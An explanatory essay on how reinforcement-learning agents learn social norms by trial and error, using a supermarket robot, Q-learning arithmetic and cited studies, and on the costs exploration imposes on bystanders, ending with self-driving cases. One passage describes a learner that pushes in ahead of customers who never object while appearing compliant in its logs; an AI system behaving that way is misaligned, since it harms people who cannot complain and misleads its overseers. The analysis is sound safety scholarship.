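# Learning norms by trial and error, and its cost to others

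## Norms, sanctions and learning by trial and error

Learning norms by trial and error means discovering a community's rules of behaviour by acting and seeing which actions draw a bad reaction. Children and new employees do some of this. Artificial intelligence researchers study machines that learn this way, mostly using reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) tries different actions and comes to favour those that have been rewarded. Learning a social rule this way involves sometimes breaking it, and much of the resulting harm falls on other people.

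For example, a robot on its first day in a supermarket might have to fetch the items on a list, pay for them and leave. The customers around it queue at the till, keep some distance from one another and pay before they walk out, but nobody has written these norms down for the robot. It could go to the front of the queue, squeeze between two people reading labels, or leave with a pack of batteries without paying, since the doors would open for it as they do for everyone.

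### Norms, sanctions and stakeholders

A *norm* is a group's shared rule about which behaviour is acceptable and which is not, maintained by the group's reactions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated environment for testing norm learning, defines a norm in nearly the same way, as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions. Norms can require behaviour as well as forbid it, and they depend on context. For example, standing shoulder to shoulder with a stranger is fine in a full lift but odd in an empty aisle.

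A *sanction* is a reaction that signals or punishes a norm violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists sanctions ranging from disapproving body language, criticism and gossip to ostracism and physical violence. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) use the word more narrowly in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, only for punishments and rewards. They distinguish sanctions from a "tell" (a message that spells out what was wrong and what may follow) and a "hint" (coldness that the other party has to interpret). The wider sense suits the supermarket example better, because a cold look may be the only reaction the robot gets.

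Even a loud sanction can be hard to interpret. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, use the example of a car horn. A driver may honk to rebuke someone or to warn them of danger, and the other driver has to tell which from the circumstances. Their formal model treats every moment when one driver could honk at another as a sanctioning opportunity, and counts a honk as a disapproval event and silence as an approval event. Treating silence as approval is convenient in a simulation but risky in a shop, where a customer who has lost her place in the queue may say nothing out of politeness.

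That customer is a *stakeholder*: anyone the agent's action affects, whether or not they use the agent or can sanction it. *Noe* (2021) simulates a grocery store that can serve eight agents per time step, where jumping the line may delay food for the agents who waited. In a real shop, the delay would also affect a man at the back who can't see why the line has stalled. He wouldn't know whom to glare at, so his loss would not lead to a sanction.

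### What the robot can do and what it may do

A robot can be physically able to do things that norms forbid. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) describes a robot, Robby, whose goal is to get a pack of batteries from a store. Robby could take the batteries and leave, but is constrained by a description of the store as an institution, with a buyer's role, a place to pay, and a norm that the buyer pays before leaving with the goods. Li and colleagues make the same distinction in their environment, where walls block movement but a move that violates a norm succeeds and is publicly sanctioned afterwards. The supermarket robot can therefore map the shelves by finding out which moves fail, but it can't discover which moves are rude this way, because being rude doesn't make a move fail.

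A safe robot is not necessarily polite. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that avoids every collision but drives in a way that strikes people as bizarre or rude. Other drivers may then react unsafely, so driving that seems rude can still create a safety problem.

Norms also differ from several things that look like them from the outside:

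- A *preference* belongs to one person. If a shopper never walks down the fish aisle, she may just dislike the smell. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) treats norms as influences on behaviour that people in a social context share, and that operate alongside each person's own desires.
- A *habit* can be universal without being a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) offers the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to. On an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people prefer to follow a norm on the condition that they believe others follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed.
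- A *law* has an identifiable body, such as a legislature or a court, that states it and can settle disputes about it. The overlap with norms is large. Paying before leaving is both a norm and a law, whereas in most shops only the other customers enforce the queue.

A newcomer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether people are following a norm or acting for some other reason. Everyone in a shop may enter on the left because the shop requires it, or because the baskets are there.

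### Why nobody can program all the norms in beforehand

The robot's makers can write down some of the rules. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little equipped a simulated supermarket with twelve automatic monitors for norm violations such as shoplifting, putting food back on the wrong shelf, leaving a cart unattended, blocking the exit and coming too close to another shopper. None of the twelve covers queuing. Even a careful designer has to turn "too close" and "too long" into numbers, and the right numbers depend on the place and on how crowded it is.

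*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) gives general reasons why norms are hard to list in full. Norms are dense, meaning that a group classifies almost everything its members do as acceptable or not, so the list for even one shop would be very long. They vary from group to group and can shift quickly, sometimes within a single series of interactions. People often state them incompletely, if at all. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that a group's classification scheme may be entirely implicit. An outsider to such a group can learn the scheme only by noticing what people do without punishment and what they avoid or punish, or by asking members about particular cases.

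Many norms are also arbitrary. Researchers call these "silly rules". Rules about dress or greetings, for instance, do nothing directly for anyone's welfare, but groups still enforce them vigorously. The robot's makers might work out a useful rule from its purpose, since it is easy to see why people object to a blocked exit, but they can't use purpose to work out which of two identical doors people are expected to leave by. When the robot breaks a rule, people's reactions often don't identify which one. Silence, avoidance and withdrawal of cooperation are typical sanctions, as Wynn and colleagues point out, and each could have many explanations.

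The robot can start with some knowledge of norms. Its makers can program in the obvious rules, and a language model trained on human text will already have learned about queues. But the robot will still have to learn some local norms on the spot.

### Reinforcement learning in words and symbols

At each moment the agent is in some *state* $s$, which includes details such as where the robot stands, who is waiting at the till and what is in the basket. It takes an *action* $a$, such as moving forward or waiting. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives a number, the *reward* $r$. Designers choose the rewards so that doing the job well earns a high total. A *policy* $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards.

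The choice of state matters for norms. If the state omits whether the robot has paid, walking out with paid goods and walking out with stolen ones look identical, and no policy defined on those states can treat them differently.

Q-learning is one of the simplest methods and works well as an example. The agent keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. The entry estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions from then on, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

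$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the error in the old estimate: the reward received, plus the discounted value of the best action available in the new state, minus the old entry. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The learning rate $\alpha$, above 0 and at most 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. At $\alpha = 1$ the agent discards the old estimate, and at small values it averages over many experiences.

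An agent could always take the action with the highest entry in the table, which is the *greedy* choice, but then it may never discover that an untried action is better. *Exploration* means choosing an action to learn about it rather than because it looks best now. Under the most common rule, epsilon-greedy, the agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry. *Learning to Play* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with a greedy shopper who knows one route to the supermarket, takes it every time, and never finds out whether there is a shorter one.

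Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows that if the rule's random draw covers all the available actions, each keeps a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ divided by their number. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and five actions, that is at least 2% per step for each, however bad the action looks. In Murphy's own example, which has two actions and the same $\varepsilon$, the worse action gets 5% whether the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Designers can shrink $\varepsilon$ towards zero over time, but while it stays above zero, the rule gives a shove the same chance of being tried as a slightly slower aisle.

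To say how much learning costs, theorists use *regret*, the gap between what a learner achieves and what a reference policy would have achieved. The usual reference is the best possible policy. In the setting of *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025), where that policy earns $g^*$ per step on average in the long run, the usual definition of regret after $T$ steps is

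$$\text{Regret}(T) = T g^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t$$

If the best policy would average half a point per step and the robot has collected 380 points in 1,000 steps, its regret is 500 − 380 = 120 points. Regret is measured in the agent's own reward, so it leaves out anything the reward leaves out, including the minutes other customers spend waiting.

### How a norm enters the learner

The usual way to make such a learner care about norms is to take points off when someone sanctions it. In the notation of Li and colleagues, slightly simplified,

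$$R_t = R_t^{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\omega_t$$

where $\omega_t$ is 1 if the agent's latest move drew a sanction and 0 if it did not, and $\lambda > 0$ is the size of the penalty. Q-learning needs no other change. The penalty flows into the table through $r$, and actions that attract sanctions sink.

The designer has to choose $\lambda$, which sets the trade-off between completing the task and following the norms. Scheutz and Little deducted 1 point for each time step and 50 for each violation so, ignoring discounting, a detour of up to 50 steps is worth making to avoid one violation. Tzeng and colleagues gave +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a sanction, with a further −0.5 when the agent itself had violated a norm.

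*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) illustrates the effect of the choice with a small example. A driving agent is subject to two norms, one against stopping on the road and one against speeding, and keeps separate tables for the task and for violations. The last two columns below combine these tables using two values of $\lambda$.

| Action | Task value | Violation value | Combined, $\lambda = 10$ | Combined, $\lambda = 50$ |
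|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 100 | −1 | 90 | 50 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 | 70 | 30 |

At $\lambda = 10$ the agent stops on the road and incurs the penalty. It drives lawfully at 50 only once $\lambda$ exceeds 40. A penalised learner follows a norm when the penalty for violating it is greater than the reward gained. If the designer underestimates the task value, the agent learns a policy that violates the norm, and it continues to do so long after it has finished exploring.

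In the supermarket example, suppose that reaching the till earns 10 points and ends the task, that $\lambda$ is 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, and that all entries in the table start at zero. While exploring, the robot goes to the front of the queue, and someone objects. The reward is 10 − 20 = −10, and the entry for jumping the queue falls from 0 to −5. This is below the 0 for waiting, so the robot learns not to jump the queue. If the same customers are too polite to object, the reward is +10 and the entry rises to +5, so the robot learns to jump queues, even though the customers lose just as much time.

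Even where people do object, the robot receives the signal only after the violation, when the woman at the front has already lost her place. The value of $\omega_t$ depends on what the agent did and what happened next, so it does not exist at the moment of choice. Unless the robot has another source of information, such as a warning or the sight of someone else being told off, its estimates for waiting and pushing in are both zero before the first attempt. Raising $\lambda$ from 20 to 2,000 makes the penalty larger but changes neither estimate. It does not make a repeat any rarer either. After one sanction at either setting, waiting looks better than pushing in, and the random draws of the epsilon-greedy rule pick pushing in equally often.

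## Why exploration breaks norms

A learner breaks norms because it has to try an action to find out whether people will punish that action or not mind it. The supermarket robot learned to wait at the till only after it had pushed in front of a woman and someone had objected.

The robot may learn only that pushing in is bad in that one state, because Q-learning updates one entry per step. Suppose the table distinguishes thirty squares of floor near the till, four queue lengths, and whether the robot has paid. That makes 30 × 4 × 2 = 240 states, each with its own entry for pushing in. A sanction in one state leaves the other 239 entries at zero. The penalty doesn't usually spread to neighbouring states, since the update formula passes back the value of the *best* action in the next state, and a penalised action is rarely the best one. The robot therefore needs at least 240 violations to learn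 that pushing in is bad in every state, whereas a human newcomer would need one at most.

### The first violation

The problem exists even without tables, though tables make it worse. Imagine two shops that differ in a single rule. In one, customers punish anyone who leaves by the left-hand door, and in the other nobody cares. A robot that learns only from its own rewards has the same experience in both shops until it first uses that door, so until then it must behave the same way in both (or, if it chooses at random, with the same probabilities). Either it will try the door in both shops and break the rule in one, or it will try it in neither and never find out that the door was the quicker way out of the tolerant shop.

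*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) similarly says of physical danger that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it as such. A survey, *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), says some safety violations during training are inevitable unless the agent has full knowledge of its environment or perfect prior knowledge.

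A little prior knowledge can make exploration much safer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Someone who knows very little about tigers can still see that the book is safer. Common exploration rules don't use even that much knowledge. Epsilon-greedy explores by choosing actions at random. R-max assumes that untried actions have high rewards, so a robot using it would favor shoving people until it had shoved someone.

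### How many violations to expect

Suppose that one of the robot's five actions is forbidden in every state and that $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so that each step carries a 2% chance of a random violation. Over an episode of 200 steps, that gives

$$\frac{0.1}{5} \times 200 = 4$$

violations on average. The figure holds even after the robot has learned the norm perfectly, because the random draws ignore the table. The chance of getting through an episode without any violation is $0.98^{200}$, or just under 2%. Ten such robots exploring at once would commit 40 violations between them.

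The obvious remedy is to explore less over time. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the exploration rate at step $t$, the expected number of violations from random draws in $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_T] = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t$$

With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, the sum is roughly $\ln T + 0.58$, which gives about 1.2 violations in 200 steps. The table compares this with a constant rate and a rate that falls faster.

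| Exploration rate | 200 steps | 2,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.1 | 4 | 40 | 20,000 |
| $1/t$ | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| $1/t^2$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under the $1/t$ schedule, the expected number of violations grows slowly but without limit, by nearly half a violation for every tenfold increase in running time. Only the last schedule, $1/t^2$, limits the total, and it does so by virtually ending exploration. The numbers in the table also apply to random trials of each of the four permitted actions. Under $1/t^2$, if one of these is better than the robot's current favourite, the robot will randomly try it an average of only a third of a time, however long it runs.

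Even the $1/t$ schedule explores too little for a robot that has 240 states to learn about, since it gives each action fewer than three random trials in a million steps. A designer can fix this by counting $t$ separately in each state, but then the violations from each state add up. If the robot visits each of its 240 states 200 times, the expected total is about 280 violations, still well below the 960 that a constant rate of 0.1 would produce over the same 48,000 steps.

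*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) warns that being safe with high probability at every step is a weak guarantee, because an agent that runs long enough will take a dangerous action with probability 1. For example, a risk of one in 10,000 per step gives a 63% chance of at least one dangerous action within 10,000 steps.

### Why a larger penalty does not prevent it

As in the queue example, the size of the penalty $\lambda$ does not affect the robot's estimates until the first sanction. A more sophisticated agent could account for penalties in advance, for instance by assuming that any untried action has a 5% chance of drawing a sanction. With 10 points to gain and a penalty of 20, trying something new is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 points on average. With a penalty of 2,000, it is worth 10 − 100 = −90, which deters the agent from *every* untried action, including the ones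 it needs for its job. To avoid violations and still explore, the agent needs some reason to think that shoving is more likely to be forbidden than turning left, and changing $\lambda$ does not provide one.

An agent that ranks norms above its task still breaks them while it learns. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a learner developed by Neufeld keeps a table of expected violations, rules out actions that exceed a threshold, and picks the most rewarding of the rest. After learning, no amount of reward can make it choose an action above the threshold. During learning, though, it builds its estimates by counting the violations it has just committed. The norms are already written into the software that does the counting, but the agent still has to break them to find out where they apply.

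### Learners that generalise

Most current reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which gives similar states similar estimates. An objection at one square can then lower the estimate for pushing in at all the nearby squares, and the 240 first violations might shrink to a handful. Generalising cannot prevent the first violation of an unfamiliar norm, because the robot has nothing to generalise from until someone objects. The robot may also generalise wrongly. If customers object when it leaves by the left-hand door, it may start avoiding all left-hand doors, or all doors.

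Neural networks can also forget what they have learned to avoid. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, point out that a table-based agent never loses what it has learned, whereas a network learns from a stream of recent experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding catastrophes, they become rarer in that stream, until almost nothing in the training data discourages them and the policy can drift back. The researchers compare this to a self-driving car that must periodically hit a few pedestrians to keep learning to avoid them. Their remedy is a second network, trained on a permanent record of the states that led up to each catastrophe. This helps prevent repeats, but the agent must still cause catastrophes to build the record.

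In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether very large penalties would be enough to prevent catastrophes. They defined certain outcomes in Atari games as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. Agents without any oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Other agents received a penalty for each catastrophe. In two of the three games, this penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in a whole episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The penalized agents caused far fewer catastrophes, but the rate did not appear to be heading toward zero in any of the games. In Pong, the researchers found that catastrophes continued because of forgetting.

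These experiments are old and used small networks, and a modern system might forget less. But the language-model agents that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 also kept violating norms throughout their runs, including after most of their learning was over.

### Late, vague and missing sanctions

So far, every violation has drawn an immediate and unmistakable sanction, but real customers don't always object. Suppose they object to only one queue-jump in four. The first objection then comes, on average, at the fourth attempt, and each attempt before it earns the robot 10 points for reaching the till, which makes pushing in look better. With a learning rate of 0.5, three unopposed attempts raise the entry for pushing in from 0 to 8.75, and one objection, worth 10 − 20 = −10 points, lowers it to about −0.6. With a lower learning rate of 0.1, the three attempts raise the entry to 2.7 and the objection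 lowers it only to 1.4. The robot then pushes in again, because the entry for waiting, which it hasn't tried, is still zero.

A vague sanction has a similar effect. If a shopper glares while the robot is standing too close to her, blocking the shelf and holding a melon it isn't going to buy, Q-learning assigns the penalty to the robot's most recent action. The robot then has to repeat some of the three behaviors separately to find out which one she minded.

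Delayed sanctions are even worse, because by the time one arrives the robot has taken many other actions that could have caused it. Sometimes the mistake comes long before anything looks wrong. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* describes actions that are harmless in themselves but lead to a state where every available action is dangerous. For example, a robot that steers a wide trolley into a crowded aisle hasn't offended anyone yet, but it can no longer go forward, reverse or stay put without getting in someone's way.

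### What trial and error can achieve

Trial and error still produces norms, even among agents that start with no social knowledge. *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (Sen and Airiau, 2007) gave an early demonstration. Its agents met in pairs, with a different partner each time, and learned from their own payoffs without seeing anyone else's meetings. The whole population settled on one convention, which wasn't an obvious outcome.

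In *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008), 225 agents on a grid chose which side of the road to drive on. Two agents that chose the same side got 4 points each, and two that chose different sides lost 1 point each. Q-learners with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ needed about 100 rounds to agree, and they settled on left and right about equally often.

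The agents never reached the full 4 points because they never stopped exploring. If the random draws cover both sides of the road, each driver in a population that has settled on the left still takes the right 5% of the time. Two drivers then mismatch in 9.5% of their meetings, and the average payoff is 0.905 × 4 − 0.095 × 1 ≈ 3.5. The researchers also used this level to judge that a norm had emerged. In the road example, a mismatch is a collision, so nearly one meeting in ten ends in a crash even after everyone has learned the rule.

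The driving game makes learning easy because a mismatch hurts both drivers equally and at once. No agent can harm another without also being harmed. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied a setting closer to the norms of a real community, where third parties punish violations and have to learn how to punish.

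Their agents lived in a small two-dimensional world and ate berries for points. Each population had twelve agents, and eight of them played together in each 1,000-step episode. Every agent had its own neural network, saw only coloured pixels, and began by acting at random. The berries came in 24 colours. Pink berries were poisonous, and their colour was the only sign of it. A hundred steps after an agent ate a pink berry, the berries it ate became worth 1 point instead of 4.

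The agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which cost the user 20 points and the target 35. Where a berry was taboo, anyone who ate it changed colour in the eyes of the others, though not in its own. Punishing an agent marked in this way earned the punisher a net 15 points and removed the mark. The researchers compared three conditions:

- In the *no rules* condition, no berry was taboo.
- In the *important rule* condition, the poisonous berry was taboo.
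- In the *silly rule* condition, the poisonous berry and one harmless berry were both taboo.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. The time they spent poisoned did not fall during training, which shows how much a delay of 100 steps can impair this kind of learner. With a taboo, the punishment came sooner after the mistake, and the agents learned to leave pink berries alone. After the initial learning period, groups with a taboo earned more total reward than groups without one, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier preprint, had also reported that agents benefit from a taboo on poison.

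Punishing agents for eating a harmless berry wastes points, yet midway through training, the groups with this silly rule earned the most. The order in which the agents learned explains why. They first stopped punishing agents who had broken no taboo, then got better at punishing those marked as violators, and finally began to avoid taboo berries themselves. Punishing is the same skill whatever the rule, so the extra early violations caused by a second taboo gave the agents more practice at it. Punishment became more reliable, and the agents then learned faster to avoid the poisonous berry. Later in training, groups with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one.

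Köster and colleagues tested what individual agents had learned by placing each one in a room with only a single object. Agents trained with the silly rule were slower to approach the poisonous berry and quicker to punish a marked agent than those trained with the important rule alone.

So agents can learn both to comply with norms and to enforce them by trial and error, but this is not very reassuring, for two reasons. First, learning took a long time. The researchers' "early" phase of training lasted 200 million steps, which would take a supermarket robot more than six years at one step per second. Second, the violations had no victims. Berries were plentiful, and an agent that ate a poisonous one harmed only itself, so the agents could make a great many mistakes that would have been intolerable in a shop. The researchers also fixed the taboos and the reward for punishing in advance, and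 they acknowledge that they did not show that punishment would arise by itself.

### Moving the trials into a simulator

Because simulated violations have no victims, a robot could do all its exploring in simulation. It could practice queuing there, pushing in many times as it learns, and be fully trained before it enters a real shop. This is a good idea for norms that the designers know about, and it would spare real customers a lot of trouble.

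But a simulated customer objects only to what somebody programmed it to object to. In a summary for DeepMind's website, Köster and colleagues describe their environment as a researcher-designed simulator that computes every agent's reward, and they were the ones who made the pink berry taboo. An agent trained under the important rule alone has no reason to avoid the harmless berry, so if someone moved the agent into a group with the silly rule, it would eat that berry and get punished.

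If a simulation leaves out a norm, a robot trained in it can learn to break that norm. Scheutz and Little's simulated supermarket, for example, did not monitor queuing. If a robot trained in a shop like that, with simulated customers waiting at the till, it would reach the till sooner by pushing in and would never be penalised. It would then arrive at the real shop with a habit of jumping queues, which is a worse starting point than having learned nothing.

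Saunders and colleagues also argued that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, in part because people change their behaviour in response to the machine. This objection was stronger in 2017 than it is today, because a language model can now simulate the customers and would reproduce many common norms that the robot's makers never thought to list. But it could not be relied on to know which door people use in a particular shop, or that the regulars there leave a gap in the queue for the man with the walking frame.

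Training in a simulator could still help the robot learn norms that the simulator doesn't include. In the berry experiments, skill at punishing carried over from one rule to another, while compliance had to be learned separately for each rule. The skill of noticing a frown and stopping at once might carry over too. A robot that had practised this could learn an unfamiliar norm from one violation, where an untrained robot would need dozens, but that one violation would still affect a real customer.

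## The costs that fall on other people

A penalty reaches the robot only when somebody objects, and its size is a number that the designer picked. The harm is whatever happens to the customers. Write $h_i(s,a)$ for the harm that action $a$ does to person $i$ in state $s$, and $p(s,a)$ for the chance that someone sanctions it. The total harm and the penalty the robot can expect are then

$$H(s,a) = \sum_i h_i(s,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\,p(s,a)$$

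where the sum runs over every stakeholder. Nothing forces these two quantities to rise and fall together. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 20, as before, and that we measure harm in minutes of other people's time.

| What the robot does | Harm (minutes) | Chance of a sanction | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves by the door the regulars don't use | 0 | 90% | 18 |
| Pushes in ahead of five people | 10 | 25% | 5 |
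| Leaves a trolley across the wheelchair ramp, unseen | 30 | 0% | 0 |

If the robot tries each action once, other people lose 40 minutes and the robot loses 23 points on average. It loses 18 of those points for the one action that wastes nobody's time. A designer who looked only at penalties would rank the three mistakes in exactly the wrong order. A larger $\lambda$ wouldn't help, because it multiplies the last column by the same factor, so the zero stays at zero.

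Economists use the word *externality* for a cost that a decision imposes on someone outside it. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to navigation apps, ride-sharing apps and other systems that keep adjusting themselves using feedback from the world. It lists seven externalities common in such systems, including that the system benefits from experimenting while users and their surroundings bear the risk.

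The supermarket's owner and the robot's maker take part in the decision, but the customers don't. Some customers may benefit from lower prices or a politer robot next year, but a tourist who loses ten minutes today won't. A sanction makes the robot's score reflect some of the customers' loss. If one point stands for one minute, the robot in the table loses points for 5 of the 10 minutes it takes from the queue. Designers can try to make it lose points for the rest, as a later section discusses.

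### What other people pay

The most obvious effect on other people is direct harm, such as a lost place in the queue, a bruised ankle or a late meal. The same action can harm one person much more than another. A teenager bumped by the robot's trolley would be annoyed for a moment, but the same bump could break an eighty-year-old's hip, and the robot couldn't make up for that by behaving well afterwards.

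Objecting is also a burden. The agents in the berry experiments earned points for punishing violators, but nobody rewards a shopper for telling off a robot. She has to stop what she is doing, risk looking foolish, and perhaps stand in front of a heavy machine. Every customer benefits if the robot learns to queue, but only the one who speaks up takes on that burden, so each has a reason to leave it to somebody else.

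Violations also reduce trust. Customers who have seen one robot push into a queue will probably avoid the next, even if it has learned to wait its turn. Some of the harm falls on the operator, which gives it some motive to be careful. The rest falls on other people, such as a shopper with a bad back who would have liked a robot's help but no longer dares to ask for it.

Some people suffer harm and cannot sanction it. The wheelchair user was absent when the robot blocked the ramp. The man at the back of the queue doesn't know why it has stalled. A small child may see exactly what happened but be too weak to do anything about it. Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, is a real example. It has sent heavy traffic down unsuitable streets, and Overdorf and colleagues point out that it has no explicit way of getting feedback from people who live with its routes but don't use the app. Some residents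 objected anyway by reporting road closures and heavy traffic on their streets so that the app would send drivers elsewhere. That took effort and some knowledge of how the app worked, and a resident without either had no way to object.

Harm of this last kind teaches the agent nothing, and a learner can even come to seek out the people who don't object. Suppose that the robot's state includes who is next in the queue. Half the customers object nine times in ten when it pushes in, and the other half never do. Reaching the till is worth 10 points, or 9 if the robot waits its turn, since later rewards count for less. The values it learns are roughly these:

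| Next in the queue | Pushing in | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who usually objects | 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8 | 9 |
| Someone who never objects | 10 | 9 |

The robot learns to wait behind customers who sanction it and push in ahead of those who stay silent. Before it had learned anything, it pushed in only when that action was randomly selected. Now it pushes in ahead of the silent customers almost every time, and it will keep doing so after exploration ends because it will never receive evidence against it. Sanctions have dropped almost to zero, so to an engineer reading the log, the robot would appear to have learned the norm.

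A neural network might do better at first, by carrying over objections from one kind of customer to the other. With enough experience it would probably learn to tell the two kinds apart, because doing so earns more reward.

### Experiments without consent

The robot's owner and maker benefit from what it learns by exploring, while the customers bear the risk without having agreed to it. Medicine has rules for this kind of arrangement. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* traces them to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the Nazi medical experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1979, which followed the US Public Health Service's Tuskegee syphilis study. The article argues that social media companies, and increasingly companies with generative AI, constantly experiment on people without comparable institutional checks.

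In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and three colleagues at Microsoft were early in asking what this means for machines that run experiments by themselves. Companies had long tested website changes on users, but a person chose what to try, whereas in *autonomous experimentation* an algorithm chooses. Bird and colleagues considered the matter urgent because companies were already trying such techniques on a massive scale, including in transport and healthcare, which people can't easily do without. The paper mainly raises questions and does not measure harm. Overdorf and colleagues cite it for their own point about exploration risks, so the two papers amount to one argument, not two independent findings.

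In a talk on the paper, Bird and colleagues used the Belmont Report's three principles: respect for persons, which they explained as protecting users' autonomy; beneficence, or minimising risk for users; and justice, or a fair distribution of risk. All three are hard to satisfy in the supermarket:

- *Respect for persons* would normally require consent. The shop could put up a sign at the entrance, but in a town with one supermarket, a customer who refuses goes without groceries. It is also unclear what she would be agreeing to, since nobody knows in advance which actions the robot will try.
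- *Beneficence* requires someone to estimate the risk beforehand. A medical review board can read a protocol that lists every treatment. Under epsilon-greedy the protocol would say that the robot may do anything it is physically able to do.
- *Justice* fails if the robot learns to push in ahead of people who don't complain.

The principles as stated in the talk also concern users. Many of the people whom the robot can harm aren't using it at all.

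The shop could ask for volunteers and let the robot practise on them. This would deal with consent, but the robot might learn the wrong norms, because volunteers are likely to be unusually patient. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, studied a similar difficulty on Twitter. Platforms increasingly let users choose their settings, so a company could compare people who chose a feature with people who didn't. The researchers found this comparison a poor substitute for a randomised experiment.

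### The case for testing anyway

People who object to experiments often forget that the alternative is untested too. A 2015 post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center makes this argument in response to public anger at Facebook for altering how much emotional content more than half a million users saw. When nobody knows whether practice A is any good, the post argues, comparing A with B, even without consent, can be more ethical than imposing A on everyone because someone powerful believes in it. The post calls the tendency to see risk only in the experiment the "A/B illusion".

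The argument is strong in the supermarket case. Suppose the designer guesses wrong about how far the robot should stay from people, and the error delays each of 1,000 daily customers by five seconds. Together they lose 83 minutes a day for as long as the robot works there. A trial that delayed 100 customers by 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes of their time. If the robot learned the right distance from it, customers as a group would be better off before the end of the first day.

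But the argument concerns a choice between two practices that someone might sensibly propose. An epsilon-greedy robot also tries actions such as shoving, which people can rule out without a trial. An A/B test also ends, and it assigns people at random while it runs, so the risk doesn't fall mainly on those least able to complain. Many deployments of untested technology neither end nor assign people at random. Joh (2025) argues that police surveillance algorithms amount to uncontrolled experiments on human subjects. The tools often work poorly, police often adopt them in low-income communities of colour, and the ethical safeguards that are routine in research are absent. She proposes recognising such deployments as experiments, so that controls can be put in place before harm occurs.

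The robot's maker can also learn without experimenting on customers, by asking the staff about the doors or having the robot watch people queue for a day. The A/B argument is strongest for what remains unknown after that. It also has no bearing on who should decide whether to run the trial. A shop that would gain from the trial is badly placed to judge whether taking 50 minutes of other people's time is fair.

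### Two cases from public roads

Companies that develop self-driving cars test them among people who never agreed to take part. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) discusses her death under the heading of safe exploration because Uber was logging thousands of miles on public roads to collect data for its software. The test driver was looking at a phone. Managers could check recordings of test drivers but rarely did, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". However, the car hit the woman because its software failed to identify her, not in order to learn something.

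A more recent and better documented case involves Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Every state forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped with its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains how the company's cars came to break this rule. The cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes compute that it was in the way and drive on, in effect breaking one norm of the road by applying another.

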